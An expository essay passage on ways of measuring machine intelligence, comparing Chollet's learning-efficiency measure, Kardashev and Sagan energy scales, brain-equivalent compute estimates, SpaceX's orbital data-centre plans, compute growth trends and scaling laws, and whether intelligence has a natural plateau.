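In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet focuses more on how efficiently a system learns than on how well it performs. He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

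For each task, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising, or how far the task goes beyond what the system's training covers, by the sum of the system's relevant built-in knowledge and its experience. It then weights the results by the value of each skill and averages them over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two programs become equally good at a card game and both start with 10 units of built-in knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 190, the totals are 20 and 200, so the first program is ten times as efficient.

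Someone still has to choose the range of tasks, the value of each skill and the level of skill that counts as success. Chollet openly bases these choices on humans. He thinks tests should cover the kinds of task humans can do and assume only the knowledge people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that small groups of things can be counted. He designed the original ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-3, on this basis. His formula also measures difficulty and knowledge by program length, so it has the same problems with computability and the reference machine as Legg and Hutter's.

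Like SAI, Chollet's measure concerns learning rather than current ability. A machine that had needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to acquire its skills could therefore score badly on the measure and still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

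## Ranking civilisations by energy, and the computation it could support

Yudkowsky and Chollet both give a system less credit if it uses more resources to get the same result. The Kardashev scale instead ranks a civilisation higher the more power it uses, whatever the power is used for. People who write about AI have borrowed the scale anyway, and one author has converted its levels into numbers of human brains.

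### Kardashev's three types

The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published the scale in 1964 in a short paper called "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations". He wanted to know how powerful a radio signal from another civilisation would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it. The answer was far more power than people on Earth could muster, so he sorted possible civilisations by how much they might have. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, quotes the definitions, which come to this in watts:

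| Type | Description | Power |
|---|---|---|
| I | technology close to Earth's in 1964 | about 4 × 10^12 W |
| II | can harness everything its own star radiates | about 4 × 10^26 W |
| III | has energy on the scale of its own galaxy | about 4 × 10^37 W |

Kardashev's example of a Type II civilisation was one that had built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson had described the idea four years earlier. Kardashev calculated that humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800 if its power use grew by 1% a year.

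In the 1964 paper, Type II and III civilisations broadcast and Type I civilisations listen. According to Universe Today, Kardashev thought astronomers were extremely unlikely to detect a Type I civilisation. Power is a sensible measure when searching for signals, because a strong signal is easier to detect regardless of its senders' intelligence. Ćirković (2016) similarly describes the scale as a practical way to classify search targets by their impact on the physical environment.

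A powerful energy source isn't necessarily evidence of a civilisation. According to the SETI Institute, Kardashev once suggested that irregular radio emissions from CTA 102 might be a deliberate message. CTA 102 turned out to be a quasar, the extremely bright centre of a distant galaxy, and quasars naturally vary in brightness.

The thresholds have little to do with intelligence either. In *The Kardashev scale*, an article on Space.com, the astronomer Valentin Ivanov says that Kardashev chose things that are easy to visualise. Nielsen points out that stars differ enormously in brightness. A civilisation that captured all the light of a red dwarf a thousand times dimmer than the Sun would be Type II by Kardashev's description but fall far short of his figure for that type. Anyone who objects to the human level because it depends on an accident of biology should also object to a level that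 depends on which star a species orbits.

### Sagan's index, and a Type I that moved

Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 W, five times Kardashev's figure for Type I. By his definition we passed that level decades ago, yet most popular accounts say we haven't reached it.

The difference comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan. In his 1973 book *The Cosmic Connection*, he noted that neighbouring types are a factor of about ten billion apart, and proposed decimals to fill the gaps. He set Type 1.0 at 10^16 W, which is 2,500 times Kardashev's figure, Type 1.1 at 10^17 W, and so on. People usually write his scheme as

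K = (log10 P − 6) ÷ 10,

where P is power in watts. Sagan's book gives only the examples, but the formula fits them. The base-10 logarithm of 2 × 10^13 is 13.3, so humanity's index today is (13.3 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.73. Each further 0.1 means ten times the power, so a civilisation at 0.83 uses 2 × 10^14 W. The Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 W, gives 2.06.

Humanity's index of 0.73 corresponds to only 0.2% of the power use of Sagan's Type 1.0. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) misreads it as nearly three-quarters of the way to Type I, and describes zero on the index as "a pre-industrial baseline". Zero is one megawatt, enough for about 500 electric kettles, and humanity was already using more than half a million times that in 1800, when its index was 0.58. To reach Type 1.0, present power use would have to grow by a factor of 500, which would take about 625 years at Kardashev's growth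 rate of 1% a year, or about 270 years at 2.3%, which Nielsen gives as the average for the decade before 2014.

The physicist Michio Kaku, whom Nielsen quotes, uses a third definition of Type I, which requires a civilisation to use all the sunlight that strikes its planet. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 W, 17 times Sagan's figure, so a civilisation that used it all would have an index of 1.12. Humanity already has five times the power that Kardashev's definition requires, but would need 500 times its current power to meet Sagan's and 8,500 times to meet Kaku's. Sharma mixes up the definitions, attributing Sagan's figure of 10^16 W to Kardashev and describing it as the energy that strikes a planet.

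Kardashev and Sagan both also considered ranking civilisations by the information they store, as Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) explains. If a million bits, about one book, counts as zero and each factor of ten again adds 0.1, Sagan's 1973 estimate for humanity gives 0.8 or 0.9. More recent estimates run from 10^18 to 10^25 bits, or 1.2 to 1.9, depending on whether video and computer storage count. This measure counts bits whether or not anyone uses them, so a warehouse full of unwatched security footage would count for more than every book ever written, even though information seems closer to intelligence than energy does.

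### The Cognitive Kardashev Scale

Sharma's preprint is an attempt to connect energy with thinking more directly. The calculation has two steps:

computation per second = total power × share spent on computing × operations per joule

brain-equivalents = computation per second ÷ one brain's processing rate.

Sharma assumes that hardware performs 10^12 FLOP per joule and that a human brain is worth 10^16 FLOP per second. If a civilisation spent all of its power on computing, the results would be:

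| Civilisation | Power | FLOP per second | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth today (0.73) | 2 × 10^13 W | 2 × 10^25 | 2 billion |
| Type I | 10^16 W | 10^28 | 1 trillion |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 3.8 × 10^38 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Type III | 4 × 10^37 W | 4 × 10^49 | 4 × 10^33 |

No civilisation could spend all its energy on computing, because it also has to grow food and heat homes. Sharma therefore calculates smaller shares. A Type I civilisation that spent 1% would have 10^14 W for its computers, which would perform 10^26 FLOP per second. That equals ten billion brains, or about one per person in a population of ten billion. For Type II at 1%, the same arithmetic gives 38 billion brain-equivalents per person, although Sharma's text says "several billion".

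These estimates come from a single author, Sharma, who says they are upper limits on capacity, not counts of minds. Sharma thinks the combined uncertainty could make them wrong by a factor of 30 to 100 in either direction.

Some of that uncertainty comes from the hardware. A FLOP isn't quite a standard unit, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and less precise arithmetic takes much less energy. El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, performs about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per joule at high precision. Nvidia's B200 chip can reach about 4 × 10^13 at its peak at the lowest precision, nearly 700 times as many. Sharma's figure of 10^12 lies between the two, partly because real computers spend a lot of energy on cooling and moving data. It is also far below the Landauer limit, the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows for ordinary computing.

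Better chips let a civilisation run more brain-equivalents without changing its Kardashev type. If one Type I civilisation had chips a hundred times as efficient as another's, it could do a hundred times as much computing with the same amount of power. Kardashev had no reason to record this difference, but it matters when his scale is used to compare minds.

Sharma also estimates how much computing humanity does today. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 W, or 0.24% of the world's energy. Perhaps 5% to 30% of that computing was for AI, which comes to between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP per second after allowing for cooling and other overheads, or 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Sharma later says that Earth already supplies "tens of millions" of brain-equivalents, but that figure matches a scenario in which AI uses 1%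 of the world's energy.

Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine thinking, because today's energy could support far more of it than people use. This holds for current use, but energy would be a serious constraint on running a brain-equivalent for everyone until hardware improves. On the same figures, all the energy humanity uses would run only one brain-equivalent for every four people, leaving none for anything else.

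### Why estimates of the brain differ so much

Nobody knows how many FLOP per second equal a brain's computation, partly because scientists disagree about which events in a brain count as steps of computation. Sharma gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and later extends the upper end to 10^18. The lowest estimates include only the electrical pulses, or spikes, that cross synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Higher estimates also include how each nerve cell's branches combine incoming signals, and then slower chemical changes and the activity of supporting cells.

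Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, shows how modest uncertainties multiply into a large one. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving on average 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Reproducing the effect of one spike might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP per second and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17, a 10,000-fold difference, even though no single range spans more than a factor of 100.

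Carlsmith asks how much computing a machine would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, not how much would reproduce everything inside it. A pocket calculator multiplies better than an accountant can in her head, and it takes far fewer steps than a simulation of the nerve cells she uses. Carlsmith therefore also considers how much computing it would take to replace a part that scientists understand fairly well, such as the retina, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

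If we use 10^15, the Type I civilisation that spends 1% of its power on computing has 100 billion brain-equivalents instead of ten billion. If we use 10^21, it has 100,000. The order of the types doesn't change, since a Type II civilisation still has vastly more capacity than a Type I. But a claim that machines will soon outnumber us, measured in brain-equivalents, can depend on which estimate we use.

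The choice also affects how efficient the human brain looks compared with a machine. On Sharma's figures, a machine needs ten kilowatts to match the processing rate of a brain that runs on 20 watts, so the brain is 500 times as efficient. If 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, it is only 50 times as efficient.

### Computers the size of a solar system

In the late 1990s, the programmer Robert Bradbury imagined a civilisation that used nearly all of its star's energy for computing. He called the computer a Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls, because it consists of several Dyson spheres, one inside another. The innermost shell runs on starlight and gives off heat. Each shell outside it runs on heat from the shell before and gives off heat at a lower temperature, and the outermost shell radiates what is left into space.

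Nesting the shells gets more work out of the same light, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the next shell can convert some of that heat back into electricity. Suppose the inner shell converts 30% of the starlight into electricity and the next one converts 20% of the heat that reaches it. All of the star's energy still passes outwards through the second shell, so the two together run their computers on the equivalent of 50% of the star's output. A civilisation with either one shell or two would be Type II, but the one with two shells could do two-thirds more computing with the same chips.

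Anders Sandberg examined the physics of such computers in a 1999 paper on "Jupiter brains", machines the size of a planet or larger. These machines have to get rid of heat and send signals between their parts. Light takes more than 15 minutes to cross a shell as wide as Earth's orbit, so a computation involving the whole machine would be slow, however fast its chips were.

### SpaceX and "Kardashev II"

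SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, invoked the Kardashev scale when it acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026. A memo signed by Musk and posted on SpaceX's website, quoted in Scientific American, gives the power and cooling needs of data centres on Earth as the reason for the merger. SpaceX plans to launch up to a million satellites to serve as solar-powered data centres in orbit. According to Telecompetitor, the memo calls this "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which has to license the satellites, repeated the phrase in a post about the application, adding "according to the applicant".

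Musk correctly claims in the memo that a millionth of the Sun's energy is over a million times what civilisation uses. The actual ratio is about 19 million. Using that much power would raise humanity's Kardashev index to 1.46. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk’s companies plan to build AI data centres, in space* also quotes an estimate that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts a tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity annually.

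A hundred gigawatts is enormous for a data centre but only 0.5% of the power humanity uses. Current Starlink satellites last about five years, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk quiere dominar el sistema solar con su nuevo megaproyecto*. If the new satellites lasted as long, the fleet would stop growing at 500 gigawatts, and humanity's index would rise from 0.730 to 0.731.

Musk's longer-term plan is to build satellites on the Moon and launch them from there without rockets. Universe Today quotes the memo's estimate that this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year, enough to "meaningfully ascend the Kardashev scale" and harness a "non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power. At a steady 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching 1% of the Sun's output would take 3.8 billion years, even if no satellite ever failed. If each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at an index of about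 0.97, just short of Sagan's Type 1.0.

So the plan can approach Type II only if the rate of production keeps growing for a long time. In late September, David Holz, the founder of the AI image company Midjourney, suggested that a small space industry starting in 2030 and doubling its output every year would reach Type I in 2064 and Type II in 2098. Clubic's *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles* reports that Musk thought this estimate far too cautious. The arithmetic works, since 34 doublings multiply output by 17 billion, but it is doubtful whether a real industry could double 68 times in a row. SpaceX plans to begin deploying the computing satellites as early as 2028, according to Fortune (2026). El Cronista reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the idea a dream.

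Musk also described the merger's aim as "scaling to make a sentient sun" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Kardashev scale does not support this idea, because a civilisation could collect a star's worth of power without producing any mind. If Musk's satellites do think, it will be because of the programs they run.

### Three hard cases

A civilisation with no computers could surround its star with mirrors and use all the light to melt asteroids for metal. If it had ten billion inhabitants with brains like ours, those brains would together use less than one part in a thousand trillion of its power. Its index would be 2.06, far above that of a Type I civilisation that runs ten billion brain-equivalents on 1% of its energy. This ranking suits Kardashev's purpose, because an astronomer would find the mirrors and furnaces much easier to spot, but it is probably the wrong way round as a ranking of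 intelligence.

High energy use is some evidence that a civilisation is, or once was, good at engineering, since probably only very intelligent beings could surround a star with mirrors. But living things can also capture a lot of energy without any engineering. Earth's plants and algae take in roughly 10^14 W of sunlight through photosynthesis, several times what humanity uses, without being more intelligent than we are.

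Sharma's formula handles the asteroid melters correctly if we enter the share of power they spend on computing, which is zero. But it does no better than Kardashev's scale with a Matrioshka brain that spends all its power repeatedly adding one and one. That machine performs 3.8 × 10^38 FLOP per second and counts as 3.8 × 10^22 brain-equivalents, but it can't plan a route or hold a conversation, and it would perform very badly in nearly all of Legg and Hutter's environments. It still has real computing capacity, so with better software it might quickly become a superintelligence, without any change in its Kardashev type or number of brain-equivalents.

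A machine could also be superintelligent while using very little power. Suppose one outthinks every human in virtually all domains and runs on 20 megawatts. That is enough to supply 20,000 homes, by the Hindustan Times' rule of thumb of one megawatt per thousand homes. If the machine were ranked as a civilisation, its Kardashev index would be 0.13. It would amount to 2,000 brain-equivalents on Sharma's figures.

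| | Kardashev index | Brain-equivalents in use | Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid melters with no computers | 2.06 | 0 from machines | no |
| Star-sized machine adding one and one | 2.06 | 3.8 × 10^22 | no |
| Machine on a town's power | 0.13 | 2,000 | yes |

The machine in the town is imaginary, but its power supply doesn't rule it out. Twenty megawatts could power a million human brains, so the town could support a great deal of thinking at the brain's efficiency. The cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale, which Nielsen mentions in a note, that might suit the machine better. It ranks civilisations by how small a structure they can control rather than how large. Engineers who can build smaller components can often do more computing per joule, though they could still use it for trivial calculations such as adding one and one.

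### What a power supply can rule out

We can still infer something about what a machine can do from its power supply. We can treat Amodei's country of geniuses as a million copies of an AI that each think ten times as fast as a person. If matching a person at normal speed takes 10^16 FLOP per second, the country needs 10^23 FLOP per second. On Sharma's hardware, that would take 100 gigawatts, which is the amount Musk hopes to launch in a year and 5,000 times what the town uses.

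Running the whole country on the town's 20 megawatts would therefore require much greater efficiency. Chips as efficient as a human brain would reduce the requirement to 200 megawatts, still ten times too much. The remaining tenfold reduction would have to come from software that needed fewer operations than a brain to do the same work. Carlsmith's estimates allow for this. If 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match a person, chips as efficient as a brain (5 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, according to Sharma) could run the country on 20 megawatts.

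## Total compute, and how much capability it buys

Power matters to a thinking machine because computers run on it. Anyone who doubts that the human level is special could therefore track the total computation devoted to machine thought, instead of comparing machines with people or counting watts. If that total doubles every year, the year in which some system first outperforms people does not stand out on this measure.

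The view avoids several problems with performance definitions. Nobody has to choose a reference group or a list of tasks, and a million copies of a program use the same compute whether they count as one system or a million.

The writers who come closest to this view hold weaker versions of it. Sharma asks "How much thinking can a civilisation do?" and answers in FLOP per second, but presents the answer as an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists the amount of compute in the world, its owners and its users as "important influences on AI's trajectory", which allows for other influences. Genewein and colleagues ask how much compute will be available at a given time and how it will translate into capabilities, and they consider the second question harder. Anyone who tracks only total compute has to assume an answer to that second question.

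### Four quantities called compute

Installed compute is the capacity of all the chips available to run AI, and it comes closest to the quantity that matters on the total-compute view. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many low-precision operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

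Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were probably running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its peak, so 16 million could perform about 3 × 10^22. This is roughly consistent with Sharma's estimate for 2024, which was based on electricity use and had an upper end of 1.1 × 10^22.

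Epoch AI estimates that the compute capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the first rush to buy chips, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. If the number of H100-equivalents sold grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 52 million by the end of the year.

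Much of this computing capacity is used for work that most people wouldn't call thinking. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Some of the rest ran the systems that select posts and advertisements for Instagram users. Anyone who measures progress by total compute has to decide whether to count this kind of work as machine thought.

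Training compute is the computation used to make one model. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest known training run produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, the same computation would take about 16,000 years. Larger runs may well have happened, but information about the leading companies' models has been scarce since early 2025.

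The 16 million H100-equivalents could have done the same amount of computing in under five hours at their peak speed. Chips run well below their peak in practice, so half a day might be more realistic. A developer could therefore train a much larger model by using more of the chips that already exist. Having many chips in one place makes this easier, and Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

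Developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's supply forever, though. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Within five years they are using about 80% of it. After that, their growth depends on how fast the world can make chips.

Compute per answer is the compute a trained model uses to respond. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 40 billion active parameters therefore performs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about a hundred times as many, although its training compute is the same.

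Counting operations also leaves out things that affect how quickly a model can respond, such as a chip's memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI has begun to include both when it compares hardware. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in the same year that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with half as much computation, the developer's effective compute doubles with the same chips.

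### A factor of ten billion in a decade

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends. Computing per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. That last figure is based partly on the decline in compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012.

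Multiplying the three annual growth factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down to 10. If all three trends held for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10^10. People could then run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are humans.

Small differences in the annual rate become very large over a decade. The unrounded rate, 11.25 times a year, gives a factor of 32 billion. The table also shows results for some slower and faster rates that researchers have reported.

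| | Slower | Genewein and colleagues | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per year | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Investment, per year | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Algorithms, per year | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Effective compute, per year | 6.6 | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| Effective compute, over ten years | 160 million | 32 billion | 33 trillion |

Genewein and colleagues consider the hardware trend the least uncertain. The slower figure of 1.3 is Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips specifically. The rate for algorithms is harder to establish because leading companies keep many of their methods secret. The faster figure for algorithms comes from recent research that covered many different tests.

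The investment trend looks the least likely to last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would equal the world's current output in about five years. At 1.7-fold a year, the recent growth rate of capital spending by the largest cloud companies, it would take about nine years. Epoch AI thinks developers could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

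Progress would continue even if investment stopped. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms alone cut running costs by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

Effective compute also treats better algorithms as interchangeable with more hardware, which they may not be. A new algorithm might match an old model's performance with a third of the compute and also do things that the old algorithm couldn't do on any realistic amount of hardware.

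### From compute to error

Performance has often improved predictably as developers used more compute. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI, who measured how well language models predicted the next token in a text. Some error will always remain, because even a perfect model can't know whether a stranger is about to ask for tea or coffee. On a simple reading of the results, the rest, called the reducible error, shrinks as training compute grows:

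reducible error = constant × compute^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Each further tenfold increase removes 11% of the error that remains, so ten billion times the compute cuts the original error by 68%. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

This formula is out of date as a guide to how much capability compute can produce. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla model outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little text for their size, which showed that developers had not been making the best use of their compute. Genewein and colleagues also cite cases where simple scaling laws did not hold.

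Developers now use much of their compute for things other than predicting text. In later stages of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well, and over the past year these stages have begun to use as much compute as the first stage, or more. Many models also reason at length before they answer. The 2020 formula covers neither practice nor reasoning, so a model can get much better at solving problems while predicting ordinary text about as well as before.

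The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The timing suggests reasoning helped, though developers were changing their training methods at about the same time. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November it tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

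A modest reduction in error can still make a large difference to what a system can do. Suppose a machine gets each step of a project wrong 1% of the time, and one mistake ruins the project. It completes a ten-step project 90% of the time, but a thousand-step project only about once in 23,000 attempts. If its error rate falls by 68%, it completes the short project 97% of the time and the long one about once in 24 attempts, which is nearly a thousand times as often as before.

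This example assumes that mistakes on a project become rarer at the same rate as mistakes in predicting text, which may not be true. It also assumes that the machine never detects its own mistakes. A machine that could check and correct its work might improve much more.

### Whether intelligence is the logarithm of compute

A contributor to LessWrong argues that intelligence grows only with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. The argument starts from the observation that AI models' success rate on a typical test rises along an S-shaped curve, from about 10% to about 90%, as effective training compute grows tenfold. Individual questions in human IQ tests have similar curves, with the chance of a correct answer rising from 10% to 90% over a range of about 50 IQ points.

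If the two kinds of curve measure the same thing, ten times the compute adds about 50 IQ points. The contributor calls this a rough estimate and gives a range of 25 to 100. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so AI would gain about 50 points a year for as long as that growth continued.

Raising IQ from 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 factors of ten, and raising it to 3,000, which people on the forum have mentioned, would take 58. The contributor estimates that a Type II civilisation, which uses all the Sun's power, could do about 10^25 times as much computing as today's AI chips. That would add 1,250 points, and better algorithms might supply another five factors of ten, or 250 points. A Type II civilisation may therefore never be able to build a system with an IQ of 3,000.

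The estimate of 10^25 seems reasonable, if a little generous. On Sharma's figures, a Type II civilisation that used all its power to run today's chips could do about 10^17 times as much AI computing as the world did in 2024. More efficient hardware would have to provide the remaining factor of 10^8. The Landauer limit allows an improvement of about that size at most, and probably less, because one FLOP involves many of the smaller operations that the limit applies to. A civilisation could get around the limit with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, but nobody has built such a computer at scale.

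The estimate also compares rates, while training compute is an amount. A civilisation could train one model for a million years instead of one year, which would add six more factors of ten. At 50 points each, that is another 300 points, and the total would still be far below 3,000.

The conclusion depends much more on how many IQ points each factor of ten is worth. At 100 points, the top of the contributor's range, reaching an IQ of 3,000 takes 29 factors of ten. The contributor allows 25 for hardware and five for algorithms, so a Type II civilisation could just reach it.

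The evidence for 50 points is thin. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives IQ questions to AI models, found gains of only 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026. The contributor considers this an underestimate because models' abilities are jagged, so some questions are much harder for them than for people. Differences between people also fit the theory poorly. Someone with an IQ of 150 doesn't have ten times as much brain as someone with an IQ of 100, and the contributor accepts that something other than raw computation must explain most of the difference. If one brain can be worth 50 points more than another of the same size because it works better, algorithms might also be worth more than the estimated 250 points.

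IQ has little meaning at these levels. On the usual scale, 15 points are one standard deviation, so an IQ of 200 should occur about once in 76 billion people, more than nine times the number alive. The contributor avoids this problem by using harder questions to define higher scores. For each set of questions, a 50-point gain takes a test-taker from nearly always failing to nearly always answering correctly. But the evidence that this scale agrees with ordinary IQ covers only scores from about 70 to 145.

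Several readers objected to the argument. One pointed out that the S-shaped curves partly reflect how people design tests. Nobody publishes a test that models can already pass, and designers make tests hard enough that models won't pass too soon, so the curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving. The contributor replied that the curves have similar widths when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but not against compute itself. That supports plotting the graph on a logarithmic scale, but it doesn't show that a step of a given size on that scale is worth the same everywhere, or that the pattern continues far beyond existing tests.

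Another reader doubted the size of the effect. The formula implies that a model that costs half as much to run should score about 30 points lower, but small models trained to imitate larger ones don't seem that much worse. The contributor answered that imitation is an unusually efficient way to train a small model, and that developers can concentrate on the skills their customers want. This is plausible, but it means that compute alone doesn't determine how capable a model is.

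The most important objection is that a small gain on a logarithmic scale can be a large gain in power. Earthquake magnitudes are also logarithmic, and each extra point means about 32 times as much energy. A magnitude 8 earthquake therefore releases about 1,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 6, though its magnitude is only a third higher. When a reader asked about the returns to intelligence, the contributor agreed that they can be large. A 30-point gain might raise the chance of completing a task from less than 5%, for very clever people, to more than half. The contributor also thinks that a side with a lead of about 100 points would reliably win a conflict if it could choose the terrain.

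Even if intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, its effects may not. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between. The answer depends partly on the unit used to measure capability. If each factor of ten in compute adds 50 IQ points, and each 50 points make a machine ten times as productive at research, then the same machine's IQ grows with the logarithm of compute while its research output grows in proportion to compute.

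### More copies or a better system

Total compute can grow if each system uses more of it or if people run more systems. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a model doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, though the copies might achieve much more as an organisation. They find it hard to deny that billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would amount to superintelligence. This is perhaps the strongest argument for the total-compute view, but it depends on how well the copies can divide the work. The same is true of the million copies in Amodei's country of geniuses.

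Extra copies are most useful when each has a small chance of success and someone can recognise a correct answer. If each copy has a 1% chance of proving a theorem, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 copies and 99% with 500. A computer can check the proofs and discard the failures, whereas it may take years to find out which of 500 business plans was best.

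Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are rarely independent. If all 500 make the same mistake about the theorem, the last 499 add nothing. Even if the attempts were independent, a million copies with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success each would have only about a one-in-a-million chance together. A better system that succeeds 60% of the time would be far more useful than any number of copies that people could afford to run.

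The same limit applies to a single system that searches by brute force. Suppose a problem is a series of yes-or-no choices, and a machine tries every combination. Each additional choice doubles the work, so ten billion times as much compute lets the machine handle only 33 more choices. A method that rules out hopeless combinations early might handle thousands more choices on the original hardware. Genewein and colleagues attribute most breakthroughs in search, even in chess, to improvements of this kind.

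People with a fixed amount of compute can often choose between running better AIs and running more of them. The LessWrong contributor estimates that the hardware needed to run a million AIs with an IQ of 140 could instead run a little over three million with an IQ of 90. A company that answers customers' phone calls might prefer the three million, and a mathematics department would probably prefer the million, but the two groups rank equally on the total-compute view.

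## Whether intelligence has a natural plateau

Total compute doesn't jump or pause in the year when machines overtake people, which might suggest that intelligence has no natural plateau. This could mean that progress won't stop at the human level, that extra resources will keep adding capability well above it, or that the scale of intelligence has no step where a definition could place superintelligence. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

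Suppose AI overtakes people, makes a sudden jump in ability and then levels off, so that a thousand times the compute would add almost nothing. The jump would then be an obvious place to set the threshold for superintelligence.

If governments halted AI development at the human level, progress would stop there even if more compute would have kept adding capability indefinitely. The scale might also have a plateau higher up that nobody ever reaches.

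Suppose AI improves smoothly with compute but levels off at human ability, perhaps because it has learned everything it can from people. Progress would stop even though the scale of intelligence has no step at that point, just as people stop growing even though height is a continuous scale.

The usual case against a plateau combines claims that several writers make separately:

1. Human ability is not at a physical limit.
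2. Compute and energy can grow by many orders of magnitude.
3. More compute and energy yield more capability.
4. So nothing marks a natural resting point for intelligence.

### Human ability is not at a physical limit

In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser writes that human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence". He quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who thought the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans was probably "Yes, but only briefly." Muehlhauser mentions several limits on the brain, including slow neurons, narrow birth canals and an inability to quickly do any computation that needs more than about 100 steps in sequence. A neuron takes several thousandths of a second to respond, so someone who recognises a face in half a second has had time for only about 100 steps, though millions of neurons can work on each one. In that half second, a chip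 that runs at a billion cycles per second has time for 500 million steps. Engineers can also add more chips until a machine fills a building, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

Quantum mechanics sets a maximum speed for processing information with a given amount of energy. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that living things and ordinary computers generally process information much more slowly than this. One exception is photosynthesis, in which light capture can reach the maximum.

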